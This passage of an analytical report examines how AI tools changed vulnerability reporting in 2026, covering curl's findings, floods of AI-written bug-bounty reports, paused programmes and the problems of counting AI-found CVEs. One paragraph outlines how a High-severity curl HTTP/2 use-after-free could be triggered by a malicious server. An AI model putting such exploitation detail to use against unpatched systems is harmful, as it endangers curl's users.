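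Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing", and saw no sign that it was much better than earlier tools. He said those tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, including perhaps a dozen or more CVEs. Because other AI systems had already removed many of the easier bugs from the code Mythos searched, comparing the number of finds is biased against Mythos.

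Even so, by 12 June curl had 18 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, and the Mythos scan had found only one of them. curl's dashboard shows that the project's vulnerabilities have been in the code for almost eight years on average, so most of the other 17 were probably there when Mythos searched.

However, one disappointing scan is weak evidence about the model. Stenberg did not choose the instructions or decide how long the scan ran, and he suspected that it had a high threshold for reporting problems. Another scan of the same code with different settings might have found many more.

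### A pause and a record year

In July 2026, curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month to rest, so the number of reports on HackerOne fell to zero regardless of what AI could find. When curl reopened in August, the expected backlog did not appear. Stenberg (2026) counted seven reports in the first week, one of them a real vulnerability of Low severity, and the rate was still fairly low a week later. Curl also received a rare new slop report in that second week.

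The number of vulnerabilities grew faster in 2026 than Stenberg had predicted. In April he thought curl might publish close to 50 that year, and in May he raised the estimate to at least 60. By 17 November he had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities since January, while the dashboard shows nine published in all of 2025.

AISLE accounted for much of the increase. The company had five curl CVEs early in 2026 and 35 by October, more than any other person or group had ever found. Harry Sintonen, the most successful human bounty hunter, had received rewards for 25 between 2019 and October 2024. AISLE attributed 24 of its CVEs to a single audit and announced that 18 of these were coming out that day, apparently in curl's October release, which fixed 22 vulnerabilities. One team's decision to search thoroughly can cause a jump of that size. Stenberg also credited the skilled people at AISLE who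 backed up the system's findings.

The 81 vulnerabilities are less alarming than they sound. Only 14 came from the kind of mistake that a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented, which is the kind behind many flaws that let attackers run code. Stenberg complained that AI models increasingly reported strange combinations of options that no real application would use. curl's team considered ignoring all Low-severity flaws, but the CVE Program has an appeals process, so someone else could have assigned them CVE numbers anyway.

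### One serious flaw and 45 reported at once

In late May Stenberg wrote that every vulnerability found in curl in recent years had been rated Low or Medium. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported CVE-2026-92392, the first curl flaw rated High since October 2023. Tong had used OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's service for finding vulnerabilities in open-source projects.

The flaw affects programs that use curl to upload data over HTTP/2. A malicious server can pause the upload, send part of a reply and then cancel the transfer. curl later releases the memory that described the transfer but keeps a reference to it. While shutting down, curl can store new data from the server in that memory and then treat some of it as the address of code to run. curl also sends the server information about its memory layout, which the attacker needs to get past a common defence.

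Tong's report included everything needed to reproduce the problem. Stenberg expected most real attempts to cause only a crash, because the attack depends on the size of the upload, the type of computer and the exact arrangement of memory. The report is still the strongest evidence in curl's record of a skill that attackers need, because the finder also worked out how to use the bug to run code. It's unclear how much of that work the AI did, and Stenberg only presumed that Anthropic's models were involved. Curl's yearly total counts this flaw as one vulnerability, the same as a trivial one.

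OSS-Scanner's next results were very different. On 5 November an automated email informed curl of 45 vulnerabilities, which the maintainers assessed over the following days:

| curl's assessment | Number |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all rated Low | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| No bug | 3 |
| The reverse of the truth | 1 |

In the last case, the suggested patch would have introduced the very vulnerability it was supposed to remove.

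The maintainers agreed that 41 of the 45 findings, or 91%, were real problems, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. The first figure is close to the 94% that outside security firms reported after reviewing findings for Anthropic's public dashboard. How accurate such a tool appears depends largely on whether ordinary bugs count as valid findings.

curl's standards had also changed by then. The maintainers had begun to treat some issues as ordinary bugs that they would previously have rated Low. Since 26 October they have also asked people to report Low and Medium flaws publicly on GitHub, and to use HackerOne only for more serious ones. A lower confirmed share or fewer HackerOne reports after that date would not show that AI had become worse at finding vulnerabilities in curl.

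## Report floods and the closing of bug bounty programmes

curl was one of many projects that received more vulnerability reports in 2026 than its maintainers could comfortably check. Large companies and bounty platforms restricted who could report, cut rewards or refused some reports altogether. These measures affect the public record, because a flaw that nobody reports earns no credit and a flaw that waits in a queue earns it late.

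### The cost of disproving a report

In *Needle problem?*, Bugcrowd founder Ellis (2026) says that AI has cut the effort of writing and sending a report to almost nothing, while disproving a plausible one takes a skilled person about an hour.

Each report takes a programme an hour to review, but that time is no loss to the sender. Suppose someone uses AI to write 100 reports, each with a 1% chance of earning HackerOne's average bounty of $1,090. The sender can expect to make $1,090 for very little work, while the programmes can expect to spend 99 hours on reports that earn nothing. If each report took a day to write, earning the same amount would take 100 days, and few people would try.

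Bugcrowd and many other companies designed their triage queues so that staff would never dismiss a real vulnerability. Ellis still thinks the principle is right. Checking a false report takes an hour, but rejecting a real one leaves the flaw in place and may convince the researcher that reporting isn't worth the effort. The next person to find the flaw may not report it.

It is hard to give up the principle of checking every plausible report, because each check can be worthwhile even when there isn't time for all of them. If a check takes an hour and missing a vulnerability does as much damage as wasting 200 hours, checking every plausible report makes sense as long as at least one in 200 is real. But ten people each working 160 hours a month can check only 1,600 reports, however many arrive.

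Ellis also accepts some of the blame on behalf of the industry. Platforms sold bounty programmes to customers who did not much care about security, and competed for those customers on volume. Many programmes were therefore already under strain before AI added to it.

Most reports earned no reward even when there was no flood, as in curl's early years. The security company Sophos has paid for 1,343 (19%) of the 7,091 submissions to its public programme since December 2017.

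### Fewer bad reports and more wasted hours at Microsoft

Microsoft handles its own bug reports, fixes the flaws and pays the rewards, so it can discuss its figures more freely than a platform that works for other companies. Ellis reports several of these figures from a conference talk by Joe Miller. Submissions had risen tenfold to about 10,000 a month. The share with "nothing to fix" had peaked at 42% and since fallen to 24%. An engineer needed at least an hour to confirm that a reported problem did not exist.

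If 24% of reports describe nothing that needs fixing, Microsoft receives about 2,400 such reports a month. They take up at least 2,400 hours of staff time each month, the full-time work of about 15 engineers.

Ellis does not say how many reports Microsoft was receiving when the share of bad reports peaked. The table uses an assumed figure of 3,000 a month to show how that share can fall while the work bad reports cause increases.

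| | At the peak share (volume assumed) | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a month | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Nothing to fix | 42% | 24% |
| **Hours lost a month, at one hour each** | **1,260** | **2,400** |
| Reports with something to fix | 1,740 | 7,600 |

The hours lost would have grown if the starting volume was below about 5,700 reports a month. Ellis says the load did grow.

Complaints from overwhelmed triage staff are therefore poor evidence that AI-written reports are getting worse. The proportion of useful reports rose at Microsoft, as it did at curl in the spring, which suggests that reporters had better tools. But Microsoft may also have found ways to discourage bad reports. The 7,600 remaining reports may not all be separate vulnerabilities, since "something to fix" could include ordinary bugs and several reports of the same flaw.

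### Report volumes elsewhere in 2026

HackerOne also received 130% more reports in the third quarter than a year earlier, and 22% more than in the second quarter, according to Lee (2026) in *Navigating the AI Wave*. The number of reports in October was only slightly below September's record. Lee, who runs the company's triage operations, dates the surge to February and attributes it to the release of more advanced AI models and tools.

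Lee calls January 2026 the end of the "human-only" era, although XBOW and many human researchers were already using AI in 2025. AI began to change the volume of reports noticeably in February.

Other organisations saw a surge at about the same time. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, said in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that the kernel's security list used to receive two or three reports a week, and that AI slop later raised this to about ten. Since the start of 2026, he said, the list had received five to ten a day, and most were correct. The kernel's maintainers had to recruit more people to handle the reports.

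As with curl's recovery, the most likely cause is that tools have become better and more widely available. But more people using the tools would have much of the same effect on report volumes as the tools becoming more capable, so the two can't be distinguished from the volumes.

Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) provides some direct evidence that more researchers are using AI. The company, which runs a bounty programme for flaws in WordPress websites, began asking researchers in late November 2025 whether they had used AI. The share who said yes rose from 16% in the first full week to about 66% by April. Researchers may have become more willing to admit using AI, but that alone is hard to accept as the explanation for a fourfold rise in less than five months.

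It is less clear how many of HackerOne's additional reports were valid. HackerOne's 2025 figures include about 85,000 valid reports, 7% more than the year before, according to Dataconomy (2026). Lee does not give a comparable number for 2026. If total volume grew 2.3-fold, the number of valid reports also rose unless the valid share fell by more than 57%.

Lee says that the ratio of good reports to bad ones is improving, but gives no figures. At the software company Elastic, which runs its programme on HackerOne, the proportion of useful reports fell in the first half of 2026 as the number of reports rose sharply above the previous 600 to 850 a year. Its analysts spent most of their time on reports that they closed as informative or not applicable. Both accounts could be accurate, because Lee wrote in November and averaged over many programmes.

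Payments are less sensitive to slop because programmes do not normally pay for false reports. The Block's *Crypto lost $110 million to hacks in July amid rising bug bounty* (2026) cites Immunefi, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency projects, as saying that it had paid researchers $2.32 million for confirmed bugs and that the number of confirmed reports was rising. But total payments also depend on how much programmes pay per bug. SecurityWeek reports that Google expected to pay more in total in 2026 than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025, even though individual rewards might fall.

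### What Google, HackerOne and Intel suspended

Google's Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program pays for flaws in software that Google publishes, such as the programming language Go. In March 2026, according to HWSW's *Az AI slop teljesen felborítja a bug bounty gazdaságtanát* (2026), Google complained that some AI-generated reports described impossible attacks and others described real bugs that did not matter for security. Google began to require more proof for its most important projects and stopped paying for product vulnerabilities in the less important ones.

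CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) describes Google's policy as a refusal to accept AI-generated submissions. But in the statement the article quotes, Google asks for "higher-quality proof", such as reproducing the bug in OSS-Fuzz. That requirement allows AI-generated reports but favours flaws that crash a program.

The new rules did not reduce the number of reports enough. On 1 October Google stopped accepting new reports of product vulnerabilities through the programme. Google attributed the decision to a large rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google did not publish the number of reports or the share that was valid.

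Google's pause is narrower than many headlines suggest. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) notes that the pause does not cover supply-chain reports, which concern how Google builds and distributes its software. Google still accepts reports of some product flaws through its cloud programme. Poireault writes that the suspension lasts until 2027, but Google has promised only an update in the first quarter of that year, not a reopening.

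Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, points out that Google had spent much of the year praising AI's ability to find bugs. Google could praise AI and still receive too many reports because its own teams had the code, computing power and expertise to check what their agents found in Chrome, while the open-source programme received whatever anyone's tool produced.

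HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund it manages that pays for flaws found in open-source software and that used to sponsor curl's rewards. HackerOne itself remained open. The fund had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012. Briefly's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* quotes the fund's explanation that AI-assisted research had increased the coverage and speed of discovery, and that the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had "substantively shifted".

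Google stopped accepting reports because too many were false, while the Internet Bug Bounty stopped because open-source projects could not fix enough of the flaws researchers were finding. The Internet Bug Bounty's closure is more troubling as a sign of attack capability because it implies that known, real flaws were accumulating faster than maintainers could fix them. A list of closed programmes would not show this difference.

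Intel's case is weak evidence about AI. Intel used to offer up to $100,000 for a critical flaw in its most important products. Downing (2026), in *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw*, reported in September 2026 that the rewards appeared to have ended and that Intel had given no reason. Cimpanu (2026), in *Intel ends paid bug bounties*, also reported the end of cash rewards. Intel's new disclosure programme is described as unpaid, according to Westphal (2026), in *Intel hat Belohnungsprogramm für Fund von Sicherheitslücken offenbar eingefroren*. Westphal suggests that AI tools may have produced too many reports but calls this speculation.

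HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel leállította a pénzes bug bounty programját* (2026) says that Intel is reviewing its reward criteria and that its rival AMD has paused its programme too. The article quotes neither company.

Splunk reports that two smaller companies, Superthread and Winston AI, closed bug bounty programmes after receiving large numbers of poor or automated reports, though Winston AI closed its public programme only temporarily. Splunk cautions that rising report figures do not prove that AI caused every increase.

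### How limits on reporting change the record

Most programmes stayed open but became more selective. HackerOne changed its controls in every quarter from April 2026, according to Lee:

| Period | Change | Likely effect on the figures |
|---|---|---|
| April–June | More use of minimum quality records for reporters; reviews of scope and rewards; the most critical reports handled first | Fewer reports from new accounts; less serious flaws wait longer |
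| July–September | Identity checks for paid programmes; AI agents begin closing clear-cut reports | Some reporters move to unpaid programmes; more reports closed quickly |
| From October | Customers can set stricter thresholds and limit volume on public programmes | Acceptance depends more on each customer's settings |

Identity checks make it harder for one person to send reports from many accounts. Lee says VDPs remain open to everyone, so the checks may lead more automated entrants to concentrate there, as XBOW did. A rise in AI reports to VDPs after the summer of 2026 could therefore result from the new rule.

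A cap on open reports can keep a valid finding out of the record. Apple has limited how many reports each researcher may have open at once and imposed waiting periods, according to *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026), which draws on reporting by the *Financial Times*. The Italian start-up Bynario said it had used an OpenAI model to find more than 50 possible flaws in macOS within three weeks. One of them could let an attacker take full control of a Mac, and its estimated black-market price was $100,000 to $200,000. Apple's system refused Bynario's attempt to report it because Bynario had reached its limit.

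This account comes from Bynario itself, and the company might have avoided the problem by reporting its most serious find first. But the case shows how a cap can stop the number of reports from rising with the number of discoveries. Suppose a programme allows ten open reports per researcher and takes two months to close each one. A researcher can then send an average of five a month, and that number would not rise if their AI system went from finding six flaws a month to finding sixty.

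Triage queues can have a similar effect without a formal cap. At the CVE Program's July forum, Daniel Larson of CISA warned that overloaded suppliers may struggle to validate findings within the expected disclosure periods. If a programme then hires more staff, it accepts a burst of reports from its backlog. HackerOne handled about 2.4 times as many reports in October as a year earlier, so some of the outcomes it recorded that month may reflect faster processing of older reports.

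Automated triage is the main reason HackerOne can process so many reports. Its agents now handle close to half of them, including duplicates, spam and reports that are informative or not applicable. If the agents close nearly all of the reports they handle, at most a little over half of HackerOne's reports can be valid and new. Lee says the agents match or exceed human accuracy on these simple cases, and a person reviews the report again if the researcher comments. HackerOne has not published the error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how many valid reports the agents reject or how many researchers give up without commenting.

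A refundable deposit would address the economics more directly, because a sender would lose money on a bad report. If the reward is *R* and the deposit is *D*, sending a report pays on average only when its chance of being valid is greater than

***D* ÷ (*R* + *D*)**

For a $1,000 reward, a $50 deposit makes it unprofitable to send reports with less than about a 5% chance of being valid, and a $250 deposit raises the threshold to 20%. The share of valid reports would rise as soon as the rule took effect, even if nobody's AI had improved. Some people would also leave real flaws unreported, especially if they were unsure of a finding or could not afford the deposit.

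Ellis regards restrictions on who can report, and how much, as a temporary measure at best. A vulnerability is a risk whoever finds it, so turning away the report does not remove the risk. Ellis would rather give researchers better training and tools so they send fewer bad reports. This would distort the record less than a cap on reports, because people could still report everything they found.

Some programmes have moved from public to private, so only invited researchers can take part. Ellis mentions "quiet moves to private" but gives no number. Lee says the flood has affected public programmes more because anyone can run a tool against them. Organisations usually invite people with a good record, so a new AI system has fewer chances to demonstrate its ability than XBOW had in 2025. Its findings in a private programme may also never become public.

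### Duplicates as evidence of independent discovery

Tarreau described another change at the Linux kernel that a count of credits would not show. Every day, maintainers were receiving reports of the same bug from different people, possibly using slightly different tools, which Tarreau said had never happened before. Lee reports that duplicates have also increased in open-source programmes on HackerOne because several researchers run AI scanners on the same public code.

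Duplicate reports are usually a nuisance for the people who handle them, but they also suggest that attackers could find the same bug, as with the flaws that several teams found in OpenSSL. A CVE count includes each flaw only once, however many people reported it, and HackerOne's agents now close clear duplicates automatically.

The overlap between searches can also be used to estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 30 flaws in a program, another finds 20, and 15 of these were found by both. The first team found three-quarters of the second team's flaws, so it probably found about three-quarters of everything such searches can find, which gives a total of 40. The two teams together have found 35, leaving about five. If only one flaw had appeared on both lists, the same calculation would give a total of 600.

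Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the two searches are independent, but teams that use similar AI models will tend to find the same easy bugs, which would make the estimate too low. Even so, a programme that published its duplicate reports would provide information that a list of credited flaws leaves out.

Some duplicate reports describe flaws that the software's maker has already found. Ken Williams of the software company Broadcom told the CVE Program's forum that organisations may discover a vulnerability internally and then receive an outside report of it months later. As more companies search their own code with AI, outside researchers will get fewer credits for work of the same quality. An AI system that entered HackerOne's programmes in late 2026 with the abilities XBOW had in 2025 would probably earn fewer points than XBOW did.

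### Comparing figures across a rule change

The new identity checks and minimum quality records tend to reduce the volume of reports and raise the share that is valid. HackerOne's volume still reached a new high after it introduced them, and without them it might have grown by even more than 130%.

The same limits tend to raise the share of valid reports by excluding inexperienced reporters. The improvement Lee describes could therefore come from better AI, the new rules or both. HackerOne could distinguish these explanations by tracking researchers who were already active and verified before each change, but Lee's figures do not separate these researchers from everyone else.

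## Counting the CVEs that AI systems found

The CVE catalogue seems a better source for counting the vulnerabilities that AI has found than HackerOne's figures, which cover only reports made through HackerOne. The catalogue covers software of all kinds, and anyone can search it. Two companies published very different counts in July 2026. VulnCheck reported 1,061 AI-assisted discoveries on 28 July. The next day, *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* (Verma, 2026), written for the security company Securin, analysed 186. AISLE lists 231 CVEs for its own system alone, though its figure may be more recent.

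The CVEs that AI systems found are hard to count, largely because a CVE entry does not have to include who found the flaw and has no standard way to record that AI did.

### The credits field

The CVE Program's format requires an entry to describe the flaw, identify the affected product and version, state the type of problem and include a reference. A CNA that fills in the optional credits field writes free text and can add a role from a fixed list. A "finder" identified the vulnerability, a "reporter" passed it on, an "analyst" checked it, and a "remediation developer" prepared a fix. The "tool" role covers anything that helped in the discovery, including an AI agent that searched by itself for a week, a conventional fuzzer, or a chatbot that a researcher asked a single question.

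In August 2026, Syed examined all 4,889 CVE records from a two-week period for *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records* and found credits in only 2,294 (46.9%).

| CNA | Records | With credits |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 570 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 438 | 0 |
| Linux | 416 | 0 |
| MITRE | 86 | 0 |
| Red Hat | 143 | 82 (57%) |
| Apache | 96 | 60 (63%) |
| VulnCheck | 473 | 434 (92%) |
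| VulDB | 291 | 290 (99.7%) |
| WPScan | 342 | 342 (100%) |
| **All CNAs** | **4,889** | **2,294 (46.9%)** |

Nearly half of the records with credits came from VulnCheck, VulDB and WPScan, which specialises in WordPress, so they are not a representative sample. GitHub assigns CVE numbers for many open-source projects, and people have used AI systems to search open-source code more than any other kind. A search of the credits field would therefore probably miss more than half of the vulnerabilities that AI systems found.

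GitHub often has the credits that are missing from CVE records. Syed found 238 GitHub-assigned CVEs that credited someone on GitHub's advisory page but not in the CVE record. GitHub said in 2023 that exporting the credits would have made the project two to three times as much work, and that it would return to the matter later. It published more than 7,000 CVEs in 2026 by August, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). If GitHub started copying credits into new records, the number of visible AI credits could jump without any change in what AI was finding.

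The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) copies CVE records and adds details such as severity scores, but its format has no credits field. Syed traced 43 records with credits into the NVD and found none of the credits there.

Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), who helps assign CVE numbers for the Linux kernel, replied within hours. He wrote that most CNAs leave the field empty, as they may, partly because of "the amount of squabbling that ensues" when they try to fill it. He said anyone who objected could take it up with the CNA or try to get the CVE Program to make more fields mandatory. Syed accepted that an empty field breaks no rule, and added that arguments over who found a bug would be a reason not to make credits mandatory. Syed planned to raise the separate problem of the NVD with NIST, which was collecting comments on the database's future until 13 October, according to TechInformed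 (2026).

Free text also makes the existing credits hard to count. CIRCL's *Vulnerability Credits*, an index of 27,816 credited names, lists "Codex GPT-5.5" and "Codex (GPT-5.5)" as separate contributors.

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let large AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws they discover, which may make some AI finds easier to identify. Every CVE record names the CNA that assigned it, so readers could identify these finds without the credits field. But the count would then depend partly on how readily the companies assigned numbers to their own findings.

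### Two lists that fill the gap

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, began listing the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found after the company announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. VulnCheck reports that Garrity searched the whole CVE catalogue for the word "Anthropic" and read each record that contained it. Of the 75 results, 35 concerned flaws in Anthropic's own tools or in other companies' software that connects to them. The other 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or their partners, and 28 of those concerned flaws in Firefox.

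The total depends on the rule applied to these same 75 records:

| Rule | CVEs, mid-April 2026 |
|---|---|
| The record contains the word "Anthropic" | 75 |
| The credit names Anthropic | 40 |
| The credit also names Claude | 38 |
| Anthropic has publicly tied the flaw to Glasswing | 1 |

The stricter rules are not always more accurate. One of the two credits that don't name Claude, for a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL (CVE-2026-5194), reads "Nicholas Carlini from Anthropic". Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview detected this flaw, so a search for credits that name an AI model would miss a real AI discovery.

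The Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative launched a second tracker while Garrity was compiling the first. VulnCheck merged the two and counted 1,061 CVEs. If Garrity's list then consisted of the 126 CVEs that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic, at least 935 of the total came only from Berkeley, and the total depends far more on Berkeley's rule for what counts as an AI find than on Garrity's.

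Some entries in the merged list suggest that Berkeley's rule for inclusion is broad. VulnCheck's examples from the list include a BeyondTrust flaw, almost certainly the one that Hacktron found. The flaw's CVE entry has no credit, and Hacktron is not part of Anthropic, so Berkeley must also accept evidence from outside the CVE catalogue, such as a finder's own account. The list also includes the ActiveMQ flaw that a researcher found with Claude's help. The list is best read as a count of discoveries in which AI is known to have played a part. VulnCheck could link few of them to real attacks.

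Even a broad rule misses CVEs whose finders don't mention using AI. The 1,061 CVEs equal less than 3% of the 40,323 from 2026 in Verma's comparison set. But by April, about two-thirds of the researchers reporting WordPress flaws to Wordfence said they had used AI. Unless WordPress is very unusual, the two trackers together capture only a small part of AI-assisted discovery.

### What Anthropic's ledger contains

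Many vulnerabilities found by AI have no public record because their finders have not yet disclosed them. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that its models had found more than 500 vulnerabilities, but it described only three. Malcolm (2026) pointed out in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure* that even those three did not appear to have CVE numbers, and wondered about the rest.

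Anthropic addressed part of this concern in May with its dashboard and a disclosure ledger. The ledger is a public list with an entry for each finding Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Most entries reveal almost nothing about the flaw, but each contains a hash that lets Anthropic prove later what it knew without giving attackers the details.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash or to construct a second file with the same hash. For each finding, Anthropic writes a file with the project's name, the flaw's location, a description, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings. It publishes only the file's hash, calculated with a standard function called SHA-3-512.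 The file's order and spacing follow strict rules, because a stray space would change the hash. When the period of secrecy ends, Anthropic publishes the file, and anyone can calculate its hash and compare it with the one in the ledger.

A match proves that Anthropic had exactly this description when the hash first appeared, but not that the flaw is serious or that AI found it. It also does not prove the date beside the entry, which comes from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day the company calculated or posted the hash. Outside copies are better evidence of timing. For example, Coopersmith noted on 23 May that the ledger had up to 1,611 entries.

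A company could post thousands of hashes for doubtful findings and later reveal only the good ones. Anthropic makes this easier to detect by never removing a hash and by marking withdrawn entries. As a result, the ledger has more entries than vulnerabilities. For instance, if Anthropic edits a finding's details, the new version needs a new hash, and the old entry stays, marked as withdrawn.

### From 23,019 findings to 126 CVEs

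By late July, VulnCheck had compared Anthropic's 23,019 findings, 1,611 ledger entries and 126 published CVEs. That is one CVE for every 183 findings. VulnCheck concluded that the abilities of such models had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today".

The ratio is a poor measure of Anthropic's success rate. The 23,019 were candidates, which Anthropic defines as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has checked it. The 126 probably include finds from outside Glasswing. All 28 Firefox flaws on Garrity's April list received their CVEs in February and March, before the project's announcement, and none was among the CVEs on Anthropic's dashboard in November. The ratio also doesn't account for the time between a find and its public CVE.

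Anthropic attributes the delay to a shortage of people who can check findings, report them and write patches. Its disclosure policy also commits it to pacing reports to suit maintainers. The dashboard's November figures support this explanation. Maintainers had received only 1,862 of the 6,009 findings that outside firms had confirmed. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic says that many confirmed bugs were waiting because of limited capacity. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports, including some that outside firms had not reviewed, but had patched far fewer flaws.

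Garrity's criticism of Anthropic's record-keeping is more convincing. In June, Garrity noted in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger showed only 27 fixed flaws, although the dashboard referred to 88 with a CVE or GitHub advisory. The ledger also omitted CVE-2026-4747, a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had used to publicise Glasswing. Ten undisclosed findings had passed the policy's 90-day limit. The policy was confusing because one passage promised details after 90 days or a patch, whichever came first, while another called for a 45-day wait after a patch. By late July, more than 150 findings were overdue, and the ledger had not grown since its launch.

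Anthropic updated the ledger in late August and several times afterwards:

| | 22 May | Late August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Ledger entries | 1,611 | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |

The ledger did not change for three months and then suddenly grew by 1,125 entries. Both the pause and the jump came from Anthropic's publishing schedule, so neither is a measure of AI's progress.

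After the August update, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, objected that the ledger contained 247 withdrawn or duplicate findings but only 202 fixed ones, and took this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real. The comparison is weak evidence for that doubt, because Anthropic sometimes withdraws an entry just to correct it, and the number of fixes depends on how quickly maintainers work.

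The evidence on severity is more damaging. Among flaws for which the ledger gave both Claude's and the maintainers' ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, but the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. The outside firms agreed with Claude much more often. Anthropic's dashboard compares their ratings with Claude's for 1,868 findings, and by its figures both rated about three-quarters high or critical. Anthropic says the maintainers' ratings differ because they apply their own projects' rules, which Claude does not see. The count in an announcement of "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities" may therefore fall considerably once maintainers have rated the flaws.

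The backlog has grown despite the faster reporting, from about 21,400 unreported candidates in June to about 32,900 in November. In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to send every candidate to maintainers at its initial pace. Many candidates will turn out to be false or not worth reporting. Other people's AI systems might find the rest first, and Garrity found 18 cases in which a project had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

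CVE numbers also stay hidden for a while after they are assigned. By November, CNAs had assigned 230, but the dashboard publicly listed only 95, now including CVE-2026-4747. Four of the listed findings have two CVE numbers each, so the 95 CVEs represent 91 findings.

### Mozilla's 271 Firefox fixes

*The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Mozilla took part in Glasswing and used an early version of Mythos Preview to search its Firefox browser for vulnerabilities. Mozilla says it fixed 271 as a result, more than twice the 126 CVEs that VulnCheck attributed to Anthropic's work on all software.

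Most of the Firefox fixes must therefore be missing from VulnCheck's figure for Anthropic, either because they have no CVE numbers of their own or because their records do not credit Anthropic. Both are plausible because a company that searches its own product can fix a flaw without reporting it to anyone and has no outside finder to credit.

The 271 fixes are better evidence of skill than 271 unchecked candidates would be, because Mozilla's engineers considered the flaws worth fixing. However, the number of fixes does not show how many of the flaws an attacker could have exploited. The conditions were also unusually good, since the people running the search knew the code and could correct it themselves. An outsider with the same model might have found as many flaws, but Mozilla would have had to check each one before it appeared in a public count.

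### How much of the work was AI's

The trackers have to either list a CVE or leave it out, although people and AI often share the work. Naveen Sunkavally, who found the ActiveMQ flaw CVE-2026-34197, described it as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human". Sunkavally gave Claude a couple of basic prompts and set up a copy of ActiveMQ on a network so that Claude could test its ideas.

By that description, Claude did most of the technical search. But Sunkavally chose ActiveMQ, built the test system and recognised that this finding was worth reporting. The "20%" figure understates the importance of that last judgement, because Sunkavally also said Claude's findings are often interesting but too minor to report.

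By contrast, Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found and exploited the FreeBSD flaw CVE-2026-4747 fully autonomously. But the flaw is credited to "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic", which would fit Sunkavally's way of working equally well. Someone reading only the credits could not tell which of the two flaws is better evidence that AI can work alone.

Several AI systems can also contribute to one discovery. According to a timeline that Willison (2026) quotes, researchers at the security company Wiz discovered a serious flaw in the programming language PHP on 19 August 2026 using their own tool, Wiz Atlas, and two models, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol. A comparison of AI developers could credit the discovery to Google, OpenAI, Wiz or all of them. If it credited all three, adding up the developers' totals would count the flaw three times.

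Recording who chose the target, who proposed the flaw, who confirmed it and who wrote the exploit would be more useful than asking finders for a percentage. A percentage would not solve the problem, since two people could divide up the same work differently. The "finder" and "analyst" roles already separate two of these steps, and a CNA could name a model in either. In Syed's data, the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation gave full credits, with roles, in all 18 of its records, so they are not difficult to produce.

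### Flaws that AI tools introduced

Some trackers count vulnerabilities that AI created. Vibe Security Radar, for example, starts from the change that fixed a published flaw and traces the faulty lines back to the change that introduced them. It then checks that earlier change for signs of 40 AI coding tools, such as a tool's name in the list of co-authors. Finally, a language model judges whether the AI-written change caused the flaw.

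This method misses flaws in closed-source software and in AI-written code without such a signature, so the true number is probably higher. The count also rises when programmers use AI more often, even if the code is no worse. More of these flaws could make attacks easier, but they are not evidence that AI can find or exploit them. One vulnerability can appear in both kinds of tracker if one AI tool wrote the faulty code and another found the mistake.

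A newer label could cause similar confusion. GCVE, a separate system for vulnerability records, has an optional field to show that AI was used to write or classify a record. If a person found a flaw without AI but had a model draft the description, the record would still carry an AI label.

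## The rise in total CVE numbers in 2026

Because many CVE records credit nobody, some analysts count all new CVEs and look for a jump that AI might explain. The total includes vulnerabilities found by people who used AI without saying so, but it also includes those found without AI. A rise in the total is therefore evidence about AI only if other causes cannot account for it.

The number of new CVEs rose from an average of about 4,000 a month in 2025 to 17,223 in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's public dataset *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026).

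### How Epoch AI counts CVEs

Epoch AI, a research group, takes every record published since 2020 from the CVE Program's repository. It groups them by month of publication, which can be long after the vulnerability was discovered.

For severity, Epoch uses the CNA's own CVSS score, or a third party's if the CNA gave none. If a record has scores under several versions of CVSS, Epoch takes the newest. It labels records without a usable score "unknown".

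The monthly total covers all CNAs. For some analyses, Epoch counts only CVEs from 21 notable organisations, to exclude submissions from less reliable sources. These are 17 large companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Oracle, and four open-source organisations (Linux, Mozilla, Apache and OpenSSL). Each has published at least 50 CVEs since 2020.

### Minor and serious flaws

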